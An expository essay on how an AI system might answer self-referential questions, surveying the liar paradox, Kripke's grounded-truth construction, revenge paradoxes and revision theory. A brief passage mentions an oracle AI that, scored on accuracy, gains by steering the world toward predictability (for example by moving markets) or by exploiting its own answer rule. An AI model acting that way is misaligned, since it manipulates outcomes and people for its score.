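# Grounded Answers to Self-Referential Questions Posed to AI Systems

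## Questions whose correct answer depends on the answer given

A self-referential question is one whose subject includes its own answer. Philosophers have studied circular statements since antiquity, especially "This sentence is not true", which gives rise to the liar paradox. The paradox becomes a practical problem for an AI system that answers questions because the system has to reply, while a logician can leave the sentence alone.

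Suppose an AI system must correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because it did not answer no. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because it denies giving the answer it just gave. More knowledge would not help, because the system is not missing any facts.

The question has a small literature because of a puzzle by the logician George Boolos, in which three gods answer yes-no questions, one always truthfully, one always falsely and one according to a coin toss. Rabern and Rabern (2008), in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, put a version of the question to the gods and concluded that the truthful god's head explodes, because he is infallible and has no true reply to give. Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga (2018), in *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in Its Purest Form*, found the same impasse but concluded that a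 question is inadmissible for any god who cannot answer it, because Boolos's rules require every god to answer. They also noticed that the lying god can answer either yes or no, since both are false. The problem therefore comes from the wording together with a duty to be truthful. Two obvious solutions are to forbid the question or to permit some reply besides yes and no.

### Five kinds of question

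Self-referential questions differ a good deal in how much trouble they cause, and trying out each possible reply is enough to tell them apart.

Many self-referential questions are harmless. "Is your reply to this question in English?" is about the reply, but the language of the reply does not depend on whether the answer is yes or no, so a system replying in English answers yes. The sentence "This sentence contains four words", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), is also harmless, and counting its words shows that it is false.

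A liar-like question has no correct yes-or-no answer, because giving either answer makes that answer wrong. The standard example is "Will you answer no to this question?"

Changing one word reverses the difficulty, because either answer to "Will you answer yes to this question?" makes itself correct. Such questions are called truth-teller-like, after the sentence "This sentence is true". No fact favours one answer over the other, so a system that picks one is making a choice and presenting it as a report.

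Some circular questions have exactly one solution. One example is "Is your answer to this question either yes or no?", asked of a system that must answer with one of those two words. Only yes is correct, because no is itself one of the two answers. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a sentence of the same shape, "Either this sentence or its negation is true." *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) gives a less trivial case. A says that B's statement is true, B says that C's is false, and C says that A's is false and B's is true. Following the references never ends, since A's value depends on B's, B's on C's, and C's on both of the others. Yet exactly one of the eight possible combinations is consistent, with A and B true and C false. Bae compares this to the equation x = 2x − 3, which has the solution x = 3 even though repeatedly substituting the right-hand side for x never ends.

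Finally, some forecasts alter the event they predict. A founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a version in which announcing a probability of 0.1 makes 0.1 correct, announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 correct, and 0.8 also works, though precariously. All three are self-consistent forecasts, meaning they are still correct after the system has announced them. The circularity comes from people's behaviour rather than the meaning of the words, but much as with a truth-teller-like question, several answers would be right and the question gives no ground for preferring one.

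### Why a ban on self-reference is too blunt

The simplest remedy would be to refuse every question that refers to its own answer. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) called a general ban on self-referential sentences hopeless, partly because it would exclude harmless ones. If the string of words "Jack is short" is named Jack, for example, it becomes a sentence about itself that is meaningful and true. Kurt Gödel had also shown how to build self-referential sentences inside ordinary number theory, which in Kripke's view makes them as legitimate as arithmetic.

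The other, more serious reason is that circularity can arise by accident of fact, without anyone intending it and without any sign of it in the wording. Kripke's example dates from the Watergate scandal. Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Both are ordinary political remarks. But suppose Nixon has made ten other statements about Watergate, five true and five false, and everything else Jones has said about it is true. Then it is contradictory to assume either that Jones's claim is true or that it is false. If it is true, six of Nixon's eleven statements must be false, including his remark about Jones. In that case something Jones said is false, and it can only be this claim. If the claim is false, Nixon's remark must be true, so everything Jones says is true, including the claim.

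If the facts were different and one of Nixon's five false statements were true, at most five of his eleven statements could be false. Jones's complaint would then be false, and so would Nixon's remark about Jones. There would be no paradox, even though both men had said exactly the same words.

A paradox can easily arise by accident. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), due to Charles Parsons, has someone write "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that the room is room 101. Kripke recounts a story in which Bertrand Russell asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and took Moore's "no" for the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. Kripke points out that if everything else Moore said was true, the "no" was paradoxical, not false. The same can happen to a chatbot if a user asks at the end of a long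 session, "Were any of your answers today wrong, counting this one?" Answering "yes" is an ordinary admission if an earlier answer was wrong, but a paradox if all the earlier answers were right.

Kripke concludes that no "sieve" based on the form or meaning of sentences can separate the bad ones from the good. A filter on the wording of questions has the same problem. It would have to either block Jones's complaint in every case or allow it even in the one case where it creates a paradox.

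### Tarski's theorem

There is also a mathematical limit on what a yes-or-no treatment can achieve. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich classical language cannot contain its own truth predicate. In a classical language, every sentence is either true or false, and every predicate either applies to a thing or does not. A language is sufficiently rich if it can express claims about its own sentences. Basic arithmetic is enough for this, because numbers can serve as codes for sentences. A truth predicate is a predicate T such that, for every sentence φ of the language, φ holds exactly when T holds of φ.

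By the diagonal lemma, a standard result, any such language has a sentence λ equivalent to "T does not hold of λ". If T is a truth predicate, λ is also equivalent to "T holds of λ". So T holds of λ exactly when it does not, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to the opening question, with "you will answer yes" in place of "is true".

Tarski's own response was a hierarchy of languages, in which each language has a truth predicate that applies only to sentences at lower levels. This rules out the liar sentence, but it also rules out the remarks of Nixon and Jones, because each would have to be at a higher level than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people now consider this remedy too drastic. Kripke read Tarski's theorem more narrowly, as a limit on classical languages rather than a general prohibition. A language in which some sentences have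 no truth value can contain its own truth predicate.

### Fixed points and the value "unknown"

Such a language is easier to understand if we restate Tarski's result as the lack of a solution. We can guess which sentences are true, use that guess to interpret the word "true", and then evaluate every sentence. The guess is a solution if the sentences that come out true are exactly the ones we guessed. The lecture notes *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* state that in classical semantics no set E is identical to the set of sentences that come out true when E is the extension of "true".

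A fixed point is an assignment of values or answers that a rule of evaluation returns unchanged. For a single question, the rule takes a supposed answer and returns the answer that would then be correct. For "Will you answer no to this question?", the rule turns yes into no and no into yes, so there is no fixed point. "Will you answer yes to this question?" has two fixed points, yes and no. "Is your answer to this question either yes or no?" has one, yes.

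Kripke allowed a sentence to have no truth value yet. This requires rules for compound sentences with unsettled parts, and he used those of the logician Stephen Kleene, now called strong Kleene logic. Under these rules, a compound gets a value as soon as its known parts are enough to determine it. In the table, swapping A and B doesn't change the results for "and" and "or".

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
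|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |
| false | unknown | true | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Kripke insisted that "unknown" is not a third truth value alongside the other two. It marks the absence of one.

The tables can be applied to a question from Rabern and Rabern. They ask a truthful god about a companion, B, whose name is Zephyr, Eurus or Aeolus: is it the case that you will answer "no" to this question and B is Zephyr, or else that B is Eurus? At the start, the part about the god's own answer is unknown. If B is Eurus or Aeolus, "B is Zephyr" is false, so the first half of the question is false whatever the god will answer. With Eurus the second half is true, so the answer is yes. With Aeolus the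 second half is also false, so the answer is no. Only if B is Zephyr does the value of the whole question depend on the unknown part, and it stays unknown. Rabern and Rabern reached the same three results by ordinary reasoning, except that the god's head explodes where the tables give "unknown". Here too the wording is fixed, and whether the question is answerable depends on the facts about B.

Once unknown is allowed as a value, the liar-like question has a fixed point, because the rule returns unknown when the answer is unknown. But "Is your answer to this question either yes or no?" now has the form "unknown or unknown", so it can stay unknown even though yes is the only classical answer that fits. Likewise, if the values for Bae's three speakers all start as unknown, they all remain unknown.

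Allowing gaps also lets us order assignments by how much they settle. Write an assignment as a pair (S₁, S₂), where S₁ is the set of sentences assigned true and S₂ is the set assigned false. A second assignment (S₁′, S₂′) is at least as settled when S₁ ⊆ S₁′ and S₂ ⊆ S₂′, meaning that it agrees with the first wherever the first has a value and may fill some of its gaps. In this information order, "unknown" lies below both true and false, and neither true nor false ranks above the other.

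The strong Kleene tables respect the order, since replacing an "unknown" input with true or false never changes a result that was already true or false. This property, called monotonicity, guarantees a least fixed point, which is contained in every other fixed point. Kripke showed how to build it in stages from the non-circular facts. A sentence or question is grounded if it has a value in the least fixed point, and ungrounded otherwise.

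### Four tests for a default

One possible default for an AI system asked a self-referential question is to answer only what can be settled from non-circular facts. The system could instead refuse all such questions, give any self-consistent answer, or look for a unique solution and report it. A good default should meet four requirements.

The system should say nothing false, whether it answers yes, no, or neither. Even a response that gives neither answer can be false, for example "I will not answer no."

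When several forecasts would each come true if given, the rule for picking among them should give no one a "lever", Heitzig's word, over the answer. He worries that the system itself could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the incentive for an oracle, the AI safety term for a system that only answers questions. If its developers score it on predictive accuracy, it gains by giving answers that make the world more predictable, and a widely trusted forecast of the stock market can move the market.

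The person asking can also influence the answer through the wording of the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* recounts that the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan wrote down two sentences, "God exists" and "None of the sentences in this pair is true." The second cannot be true, because it would then refute itself. So it is false, which means some sentence in the pair is true, and only "God exists" is left. The same argument works if the first sentence is "The moon is made of cheese." A system that accepted whatever made the pair consistent would let whoever wrote the second sentence decide whether the first is true.

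The system should still answer what is answerable. If it never answered, it would state no falsehood and give no one a way to influence the outcome through its answers, but it would be useless. A probability forecast of "somewhere between 0 and 1" is likewise always correct but useless. Heitzig therefore requires answers to be no vaguer than the situation forces them to be.

It should also be computable, preferably fast enough for a working system to use. Bae notes that in a finite set of n statements without circular dependence, strong Kleene evaluation settles every value after at most n rounds. A brute-force search for a consistent assignment means checking up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for thirty statements.

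## Kripke's construction: settling truth from the facts upward

Kripke introduced his construction by imagining someone who does not yet understand the word "true". We tell her that she may call a sentence true exactly when she may assert it, and deny that it is true exactly when she may deny it. She knows that snow is white, so she can call "Snow is white" true. At first this rule does not help her with sentences that contain the word "true", such as "Some sentence in today's newspaper is true." But if "Snow is white" appears in the newspaper, she has already called one of its sentences true, so she can assert the sentence about the newspaper. She can then call that sentence true, and so on. The grounded sentences are those she can eventually assert or deny in this way.

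### A small example

In the formal version, we again record the sentences settled so far as a pair (S₁, S₂), with the true ones in S₁ and the false ones in S₂. In each round we evaluate every sentence with the strong Kleene tables, using the current pair to interpret the word "true". The sentences that come out true form the next S₁, and the ones that come out false form the next S₂. We call this step J, so J(S₁, S₂) is the next pair.

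The first pair is (∅, ∅). Because both sets are empty, "'Snow is white' is true" has no value yet, and neither does its denial, so this is different from every sentence starting out untrue.

Take four sentences:

1. Snow is white.
2. Sentence 1 is true.
3. Sentence 3 is not true.
4. Sentence 2 is true or sentence 3 is true.

| Sentence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
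| 1 | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | unknown | true | true | true |
| 3 (the liar) | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 4 | unknown | unknown | true | true |

In the first round, only sentence 1 gets a value, because it is the only one that does not use the word "true". It goes into S₁, which makes sentence 2 true in the second round. Sentence 2 then goes into S₁, and in the third round the first half of sentence 4 is true. The fourth round changes nothing, so we have reached a fixed point.

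Sentence 4 is true even though it mentions the liar, because an "or" sentence needs only one true half. With "and" it would have stayed unknown. Kripke regards the liar as a meaningful sentence that fails to make a statement. He notes that if it were meaningless, this treatment of "or" and "and" would be hard to defend, since any compound containing a meaningless part would presumably be meaningless too.

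### Why the rounds end in a least fixed point

The construction works because J is monotone, which means that adding sentences to a pair never removes anything from the result. When we add sentences to S₁ or S₂, a sentence of the form "A is true" keeps any value it had, because A is still in the set that gave it that value. A compound sentence also keeps its value, because the strong Kleene tables are monotone. So does a quantified sentence, because "every" and "some" behave like long chains of "and" and "or".

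The pairs therefore only grow. The empty pair is part of every pair, so it is part of the second one. Applying J to both shows that the second is part of the third, and so on. So once a sentence has a value, it keeps it in every later round.

An infinite language can need further rounds after all the finite ones. In the endless list "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", "It is true that 'Snow is white' is true", and so on, each sentence gets its value one round after the sentence before it. "Every sentence in this list is true" can therefore get a value only after all the finite rounds. Kripke pools the results of those rounds into one pair and continues from there, and he does the same whenever a run of rounds has no last member. The process must stop because the sentences form a set, and they would run out if every round settled a new one.

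The pair at which the process stops is a fixed point, since J returns it unchanged. To see that it is the least one, let F be any fixed point. The empty pair is part of F. If the pair from some round is part of F, then by monotonicity the next pair is part of J(F), which is F itself. Pooling pairs that are all part of F gives a pair that is also part of F. So the final pair is part of every fixed point.

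In *Notes on the Mathematical Aspects of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, Fitting (1986) proved the same result without using rounds. He took all the assignments X to which a further step would add nothing, so that J(X) ⊆ X, and showed that their intersection is the least fixed point. This definition doesn't depend on the order of evaluation, so two systems that evaluated the same sentences in different orders, each until nothing changed, would agree on which sentences are grounded and on their values.

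### Grounded sentences and their levels

A sentence is grounded exactly when it has a value in the least fixed point. Kripke numbers the rounds from zero, and a grounded sentence's level is the number of the round in which it first gets a value. In the example, sentences 1, 2 and 4 have levels 0, 1 and 2, and the liar has none.

Tarski's hierarchy also has levels, but the speaker has to fix them in advance, whereas Kripke's depend on the facts. In Kripke's example, John Dean, Nixon's White House counsel, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean's statements on Watergate. Each means to include the other's remark, but Tarski's hierarchy doesn't allow both to do so, as with Nixon and Jones.

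Now suppose that Dean has also said one true thing about Watergate. Nixon's remark is then false, whether or not Dean's remark is true. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is false too, Dean's remark is true. Both remarks are grounded, although each refers to the other, because an outside fact settles Nixon's remark and that result helps settle Dean's.

If neither man had said anything else about Watergate, no outside fact would settle their remarks. Dean's could be true and Nixon's false, or the other way round, and the construction would give neither a value. So a system cannot decline to answer just because it has found a loop of references. It has to run the evaluation to see whether facts outside the loop give the statements in it a value.

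### Other fixed points

The least fixed point is one of many. If we start with the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", in S₁, it comes out true in every round, and we reach a fixed point in which it is true. If we start with it in S₂, we reach a fixed point in which it is false. Either choice is consistent with the learner's rule, but the rule gives her no reason to make either.

The liar has no value in any fixed point. If we put it in S₁, "The liar is not true" comes out false, so J moves the liar to S₂. If we put it in S₂, J moves it back. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if no fixed point gives it a value. The least fixed point leaves both the liar and the truth-teller without a value, so we need the other fixed points to tell them apart.

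No fixed point contains all the others, because one in which the truth-teller is true cannot be combined with one in which it is false. Some ungrounded sentences are never true in one fixed point and false in another. Kripke's example is "Either this sentence or its negation is true." It can consistently be true, because its truth makes its first half true. It cannot be false, because its negation would then be true, which would make the second half, and therefore the whole sentence, true.

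Kripke calls a fixed point intrinsic if it never gives a sentence a value that conflicts with its value in another fixed point. A sentence has an intrinsic value if some intrinsic fixed point gives it one. His example has the intrinsic value true. The intrinsic fixed points can all be combined, so there is a largest one.

A sentence can be true in some fixed point and false in none without being intrinsic. One example is "The truth-teller is true or it is not true." Under the strong Kleene rules, this sentence is true only where the truth-teller has a value, and any such value is arbitrary. Walsh (2024), in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, uses sentences of this sort to distinguish being inevitable from being intrinsic. A sentence is inevitable if it is true in some fixed point and false in none, or false in some fixed point and true in none. Every intrinsic sentence is inevitable,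 but some inevitable sentences are not intrinsic.

| Sentence | Least fixed point | Other fixed points | Intrinsic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | true | always true | true |
| This sentence is not true | none | never has a value | none |
| This sentence is true | none | true in some, false in others | none |
| Either this sentence or its negation is true | none | true in some, false in none | true |
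| The truth-teller is true or it is not true | none | true in some, false in none | none |

The last two rows have the same pattern of possible values and differ only in whether the value depends on an arbitrary choice elsewhere. Groundedness and paradoxicality can be defined in terms of the values a sentence can, must or cannot have, but Walsh proved that being intrinsic cannot.

### The largest intrinsic fixed point as a default

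The largest intrinsic fixed point is an attractive alternative default for an AI system. Kripke describes it as the largest interpretation of "true" that fits our intuitive idea of truth and makes no arbitrary choices. A system using it would give every answer the least fixed point gives and some others, such as yes to "Is your answer to this question either yes or no?" It would also solve Bae's puzzle of the three speakers. Under the strong Kleene rules, that puzzle has only two fixed points, one with all three values unknown and one with A and B true and C false, so the second is intrinsic.

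No fixed point contradicts these extra answers, so they could not be wrong in the way that an arbitrary answer about the truth-teller could. But they do not rest on facts outside the loop. "Either this sentence or its negation is true" is true only once we have called it true, so Kripke's learner would never reach it.

They are also harder to find, because an intrinsic value has to be compatible with every fixed point, whereas the rounds that lead to the least fixed point don't involve any others. Fitting describes a construction that runs in the opposite direction. It starts from what all the maximal fixed points have in common (a fixed point is maximal if no other fixed point extends it) and applies J until nothing changes. The pairs shrink along the way. For example, "The truth-teller is true or it is not true" belongs to the starting collection, because every maximal fixed point makes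 it true. But some maximal fixed points make the truth-teller itself true and others make it false, so the first application of J removes the compound. Fitting compares these stages to forgetting and Kripke's to learning.

Kripke thought that the least fixed point was probably the most natural model of the ordinary concept of truth, but made no firm recommendation. For an AI system, the choice depends on what an answer should mean. If "yes" has to mean that the facts support yes, the system should use the least fixed point. If "yes" need only mean that yes is the one answer that could be right, it can use the largest intrinsic fixed point, provided the search is feasible.

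### Supervaluation

Strong Kleene logic leaves "The liar is true or the liar is not true" unknown, which many people find odd for a sentence of the form "A or not A". The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had proposed a different way of handling gaps, called supervaluation. A sentence counts as true if classical logic makes it true however we fill the gaps, and as false if classical logic makes it false however we fill them. The "A or not A" sentence about the liar is true whichever value we give the liar, so under supervaluation it is true from the first round.

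Kripke pointed out that his construction works with any scheme for handling gaps that keeps the step monotone, as supervaluation does. Fitting proved that the least fixed point under supervaluation contains the one under strong Kleene, so moving from strong Kleene to supervaluation adds answers without reversing any.

A drawback of supervaluation is that an "or" sentence can be true although neither half is. A system using it would answer yes to "Is the liar true or not true?" and then decline to say which. It would also need more computation, because the direct method tries every way of filling the gaps, up to 2ᵏ for k gaps, while the strong Kleene tables need only the values of a sentence's parts.

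### How much computation the least fixed point takes

For a finite list of n sentences whose non-circular parts we can already evaluate, the strong Kleene construction takes at most n + 1 rounds. Every round except the last gives at least one more sentence a value, and the last confirms that nothing more changes. Unlike Bae's bound, this one holds even if the list contains circular references, because sentences in an unsettled loop stay unknown. Thirty sentences need at most 31 rounds of 30 evaluations, or 930 in all, compared with about a billion combinations in a brute-force search.

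But if the language contains arithmetic, no program can complete even the first round, which would have to separate all the true sentences of arithmetic from the false ones. Ordinals number the rounds, including those that come after infinitely many others, and an ordinal is recursive if a program can compute an ordering of that length. Kripke reported that over arithmetic the process stops only at the first non-recursive ordinal, and Meadows gives a direct proof in *Infinitary Tableau for Semantic Truth*. So no program could compute even the order of all the rounds.

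The resulting set of truths belongs to a class called Π¹₁. Roughly, a sentence is in the set exactly when some arithmetical condition holds for every set of numbers. Speranski (2017) proved that the least fixed point is at least this hard for every way of handling gaps that gives a well-behaved hierarchy of truths. Kremer reports that John Burgess's earlier survey of fixed-point theories and the revision theory found truth sets ranging from Π¹₁ or its mirror image Σ¹₁, which has "for some set" in place of "for every set", up to the harder classes Π¹₂ and Σ¹₂. Kripke's strong Kleene version is therefore at the easy end of the range.

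A working system can still answer questions about a finite list of statements, but over a richer language it cannot always tell whether a question is ungrounded or would get a value in a later round. If it stops early and declines to answer, it can honestly report that it found no grounded answer, but not that none exists.

### The liar seems to be untrue after all

The main objection to Kripke's theory concerns the liar. Anyone who follows the rounds can see that the liar never enters S₁, and will naturally conclude that the liar is not true. But "The liar is not true" is the liar sentence itself, so we have now asserted it, and it seems true.

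The construction avoids the contradiction by giving "The liar is not true" no value, so no true sentence of the language describes the liar's status. Kripke's learner is in the same position with the truth-teller. She will never call it true, but she cannot express this by calling it "not true", because her rule lets her say that only of sentences she can deny.

Calling the liar "neither true nor false" in the same language does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this claim is equivalent to saying that the liar is both true and false. If λ is the liar, then λ is equivalent to ¬T(λ), and "neither true nor false" becomes ¬T(λ) ∧ ¬T(¬λ). The first half is equivalent to λ, and therefore to T(λ). The second half is equivalent to ¬¬λ, which is again λ, and therefore to ¬T(λ) and to T(¬λ). Together the two halves are equivalent to T(λ) ∧ T(¬λ).

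An obvious remedy, adding a new predicate "ungrounded" for sentences without a value, would make Kripke's step no longer monotone. "Sentence 2 is ungrounded" would be true in the first two rounds of the example, while sentence 2 is not yet in S₁, and false in the third.

The new predicate also allows new self-referential sentences. Take "This sentence is ungrounded", and suppose that "ungrounded" applies to exactly the sentences without a value. If the sentence has no value, it is correct, so it should be true. If it is true, it has a value, so it is wrong. But it can consistently be false, since a false sentence has a value. The sentence is therefore not a full paradox, because it has exactly one possible value. However, we find that value by ruling out the others, and no round of Kripke's construction would produce it.

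"This sentence is false or ungrounded" poses a harder problem. If it is true, it is neither false nor ungrounded, so what it says does not hold. If it is false or has no truth value, what it says does hold, so it should be true. Philosophers call this a revenge paradox because the concept introduced to solve the liar paradox is used to build a new version of it.

### A language with its own word for "ungrounded"

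A language can contain its own ungroundedness predicate if it gives up some self-reference. Wintein (2011) proved this in *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* with a two-phase construction. The first phase applies Kripke's rounds to the sentences that do not use the word "ungrounded" and settles whether each is true, false or without a value. The second phase adds the sentences that do use the word and re-evaluates them, correcting earlier values where necessary, until the values stabilise.

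In the finished language, "The liar is ungrounded" is true. More generally, "A is true", "A is false" and "A is ungrounded" are each true exactly when A has that status. The language still contains the liar and every other self-referential sentence built only with "true" and "false".

Under Wintein's condition, the language may refer to sentences that use "ungrounded" only by quoting them in full, and its ordinary predicates and functions must not distinguish one such sentence from another. Since no sentence can contain a full quotation of itself, "This sentence is ungrounded" has no counterpart in the language. The condition also guarantees that the second phase stabilizes, because a quotation within a quotation needs only one more round than a single quotation, and no chain of quotations leads back to its start.

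Wintein himself considers the condition too restrictive for a theory of answers to questions. It excludes questions that ask whether the answerer will fail to answer that very question. Chatbot users can easily ask such questions, and no one can make them quote an earlier message in full every time they refer to it.

### What the replies cost

Kripke replied that we describe the construction in a richer language, called a metalanguage, which has no truth gaps and in which we can state that the liar is not true. He conceded that this brings back a hierarchy, and wrote that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains. He thought this acceptable because words such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" belong to philosophers' later reflection and not to everyday speech. But no single language can then express everything, since the metalanguage cannot contain a complete truth predicate of its own. It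 is also hard to keep the language and metalanguage separate in a conversation, where a system comments on a question in the same language it uses to answer and users can ask about both.

Contextualists, such as the philosopher Tyler Burge, build the hierarchy into the word "true". On Burge's view, context gives each use of "true" a level. The liar sentence is not true at the level at which someone first uttered it, so it is true at a higher level. This explains how we can first call the liar defective and then agree with it. Critics reply that avoiding a paradox is not evidence that the English word "true" has hidden levels.

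Another option is to restrict the rule that A and "A is true" always have the same value. In a method Kripke called closing off, we count every sentence outside S₁ as not true once the rounds have stopped. "The liar is not true" then holds, and the rule holds only for sentences that have a value in the fixed point. But we now assert a sentence and also assert that it is not true, so a system built this way would tell a user that the liar is not true and then answer no when asked whether that statement was true.

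The same holds for any theory in classical logic that applies the rule only to sentences it classes as safe, not just for Kripke's version. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the general argument to Reinhardt and Bacon. Let C be the sentence "C is not both safe and true." If C did not hold, C would be both safe and true, and the rule would then give C, a contradiction. So C holds. But C cannot be safe, because the rule would then make it true as well, contradicting C. The theory therefore proves both C and that C is not safe.

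Another option is to treat "ungrounded" as a third status alongside true and false, and to add a fourth for "This sentence is false or ungrounded". The problem then recurs with a sentence that says it has one of the statuses other than true. The philosopher Hartry Field uses infinitely many "determinately" operators, each stronger than the last, which is again a hierarchy. Graham Priest instead accepts that the liar is both true and false. This makes its status easy to state, but Priest must give up the classical principle that everything follows from a contradiction. Critics add that he has trouble saying that an ordinary sentence is true and not also false.

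Weaver (2010), in *Intuitionism and the Liar Paradox*, suggests that anyone who adopts Kripke's definition of truth should perhaps ignore the revenge problem. On this view, we can prove informally that the liar is ungrounded, and it does not matter that this conclusion is not "true" in Kripke's technical sense. Weaver himself prefers to equate truth with informal provability, so that "The liar is ungrounded" counts as true because we can prove it. To keep this consistent, he gives up both the law that every sentence is true or not true and the inference from "A is provable" to A.

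For an AI system, the objection also arises without any mention of truth. Suppose the system declines to answer "Will you answer no to this question?" It has then not answered no, so no seems to have been the right answer. Wintein raises the same difficulty for Rabern and Rabern's exploding god. If the god explodes, he does not answer "no", which makes the question false, so he should have answered "no". Wintein sees two ways out. We can keep a strict link between a question's truth value and the reply, and restrict which questions people may ask, or we can drop the link, so that the god may explode even at a question whose answer is no. He expects that questions about the god's own failure to answer will require dropping it. If an AI system also dropped the link, declining would have to mean only that it cannot give either answer without making that answer wrong, not that the question has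 no truth value.

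## Revision theory: testing a provisional answer again and again

Kripke's construction starts with every sentence unsettled and never changes a value once it is assigned. In 1982 the philosophers Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta independently published a different approach, which Gupta later developed with the logician Nuel Belnap. Their revision theory starts with a guess about which sentences are true, derives what would be true if the guess were right, and uses the result as the next guess. Every sentence is either true or false at every stage, so the theory keeps classical logic, but a sentence's value can change from one stage to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, the aim is to describe how we reason about truth, including reasoning that goes in circles.

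### The revision rule

A guess h assigns each sentence a value, true or false. The revision rule τ produces a new guess, τ(h), by applying the word "true" to exactly the sentences that are true under h and then evaluating every sentence by classical logic. Facts that have nothing to do with truth, such as the colour of snow, stay the same throughout. Repeating the step gives the revision sequence h, τ(h), τ(τ(h)), and so on.

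| Sentence | Guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | false | true | true | true |
| The liar | false | true | false | true |
| The truth-teller, guessed true | true | true | true | true |
| The truth-teller, guessed false | false | false | false | false |
| The liar is true or the liar is not true | false | true | true | true |

One round of revision corrects a wrong guess about "Snow is white." The liar states that it is not true, so each guess produces the opposite value in the next round, and the liar alternates forever. The truth-teller keeps whatever value we gave it. The last example sentence is true from the first round on, because classical logic makes it true whatever we guess about the liar. Under strong Kleene logic, it is ungrounded.

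A sentence is stable in a sequence if its value stops changing at some stage, and unstable otherwise. Gupta and Belnap call a sentence categorical if it is stable with the same value in every sequence. The truth-teller is stable in every sequence, but its value depends on the starting guess, so it is not categorical.

The liar alternates between true and not true, as in the usual paradoxical reasoning, but this produces no contradiction because the liar is never both at the same stage. Each conclusion holds only under the guess that produced it. Gupta and Belnap accept every sentence of the form "'A' is true if and only if A", including the one for the liar. They treat these sentences as a circular definition of "true", which tells us how to get from one stage to the next but does not require the two sides of each sentence to have the same value at the same stage.

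### What happens after infinitely many rounds

As in Kripke's construction, a general sentence about an endless list may settle only after all the finite rounds. Kripke could combine the results of those rounds because his construction never changes a value once it is assigned. In a revision sequence, the liar has by then been true infinitely often and false infinitely often, so its results can't be combined in this way. The theory therefore needs a separate rule for limit stages, which come after an endless run of rounds and have no immediate predecessor. Every version of the theory keeps the values of sentences that have stabilised by then, but the versions treat unstable sentences differently. Herzberger made them all false, Gupta's 1982 paper gave them back their starting values, and Gupta and Belnap's 1993 book allowed any values, so that one starting guess can lead to many different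 sequences.

The choice of limit rule can affect the verdict on a sentence such as "The two liars have the same value", where the two liars are unrelated liar sentences. Under Herzberger's rule, both liars are false at the first limit stage and alternate in step from then on, so the sentence ends up stably true in every sequence. Under Gupta's rule, the liars keep agreeing or disagreeing as they did in the starting guess. Under the 1993 rule, whether they agree can change at every limit stage, so in some sequences the sentence never stabilises.

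The logician Aladdin Yaqūb regards stable agreement between two independent liar sentences as an artefact of the method. He proposed excluding the sequences that produce it by restricting what can happen at one limit stage according to what happens at others.

### The systems S* and S#

Gupta and Belnap define two standards for what the theory asserts. In the system S*, a sentence is valid, given the facts, if it is stably true in every revision sequence. The system S# asks only that it be nearly stably true in every sequence. A nearly stable sentence may change its value for finitely many rounds after a limit stage, but it must then settle until the next one. Everything valid in S* is therefore valid in S#. (The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the versions for truth T* and T#.)

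The difference matters for some basic principles, such as the principle that "not A" is true exactly when A is not true. At a limit stage the liar and its negation are both unstable, and the 1993 rule allows us to make both true. The next round corrects this, but it can happen again at every later limit stage. So this principle, like the corresponding ones for "and" and "or", fails in S* but holds in S#.

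S* also has a point in its favour. In a language without vicious self-reference, one would expect "true" to behave like any other classical predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it always does in S*, but that Philip Kremer has argued it does not always do so in S#. Gupta and Belnap did not say which system they preferred.

### Three statements under three methods

Bae's puzzle of the three speakers shows how much the methods can differ on a small system. A says that B's statement is true. B says that C's statement is false. C says that A's statement is false and B's is true.

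We first look for a consistent assignment by cases. If A is true, B is true, so C is false, which fits because C wrongly claims that A is false. If A is false, B is false, so C must be true. But C says that B is true, which contradicts B being false. The only consistent assignment therefore has A and B true and C false.

The least fixed point leaves all three statements unknown, because A copies B's value, B reverses C's, and C is an "and" sentence with two unknown parts.

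Three digits represent a guess for A, B and C, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each revision sets the new A to the old B, the new B to the opposite of the old C, and the new C to 1 only if the old A was 0 and the old B was 1.

| Guess | Next guess |
|---|---|
| 000 | 010 |
| 001 | 000 |
| 010 | 111 |
| 011 | 101 |
| 100 | 010 |
| 101 | 000 |
| 110 | 110 |
| 111 | 100 |

If we start with everything false, we go to 010, then 111, then 100, and then back to 010. This cycle repeats and never reaches the solution, 110. Revising 110 gives 110 again, but the other seven guesses all end up in the cycle.

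All three statements keep changing within the cycle, so at a limit stage Herzberger's rule returns us to 000 and Gupta's rule returns us to wherever we started. Under the 1993 rule, we can choose 110 at a limit stage, after which nothing changes again, but we can also choose 000 every time. A is therefore stably true in some sequences and unstable in others, and none of the three statements is categorical.

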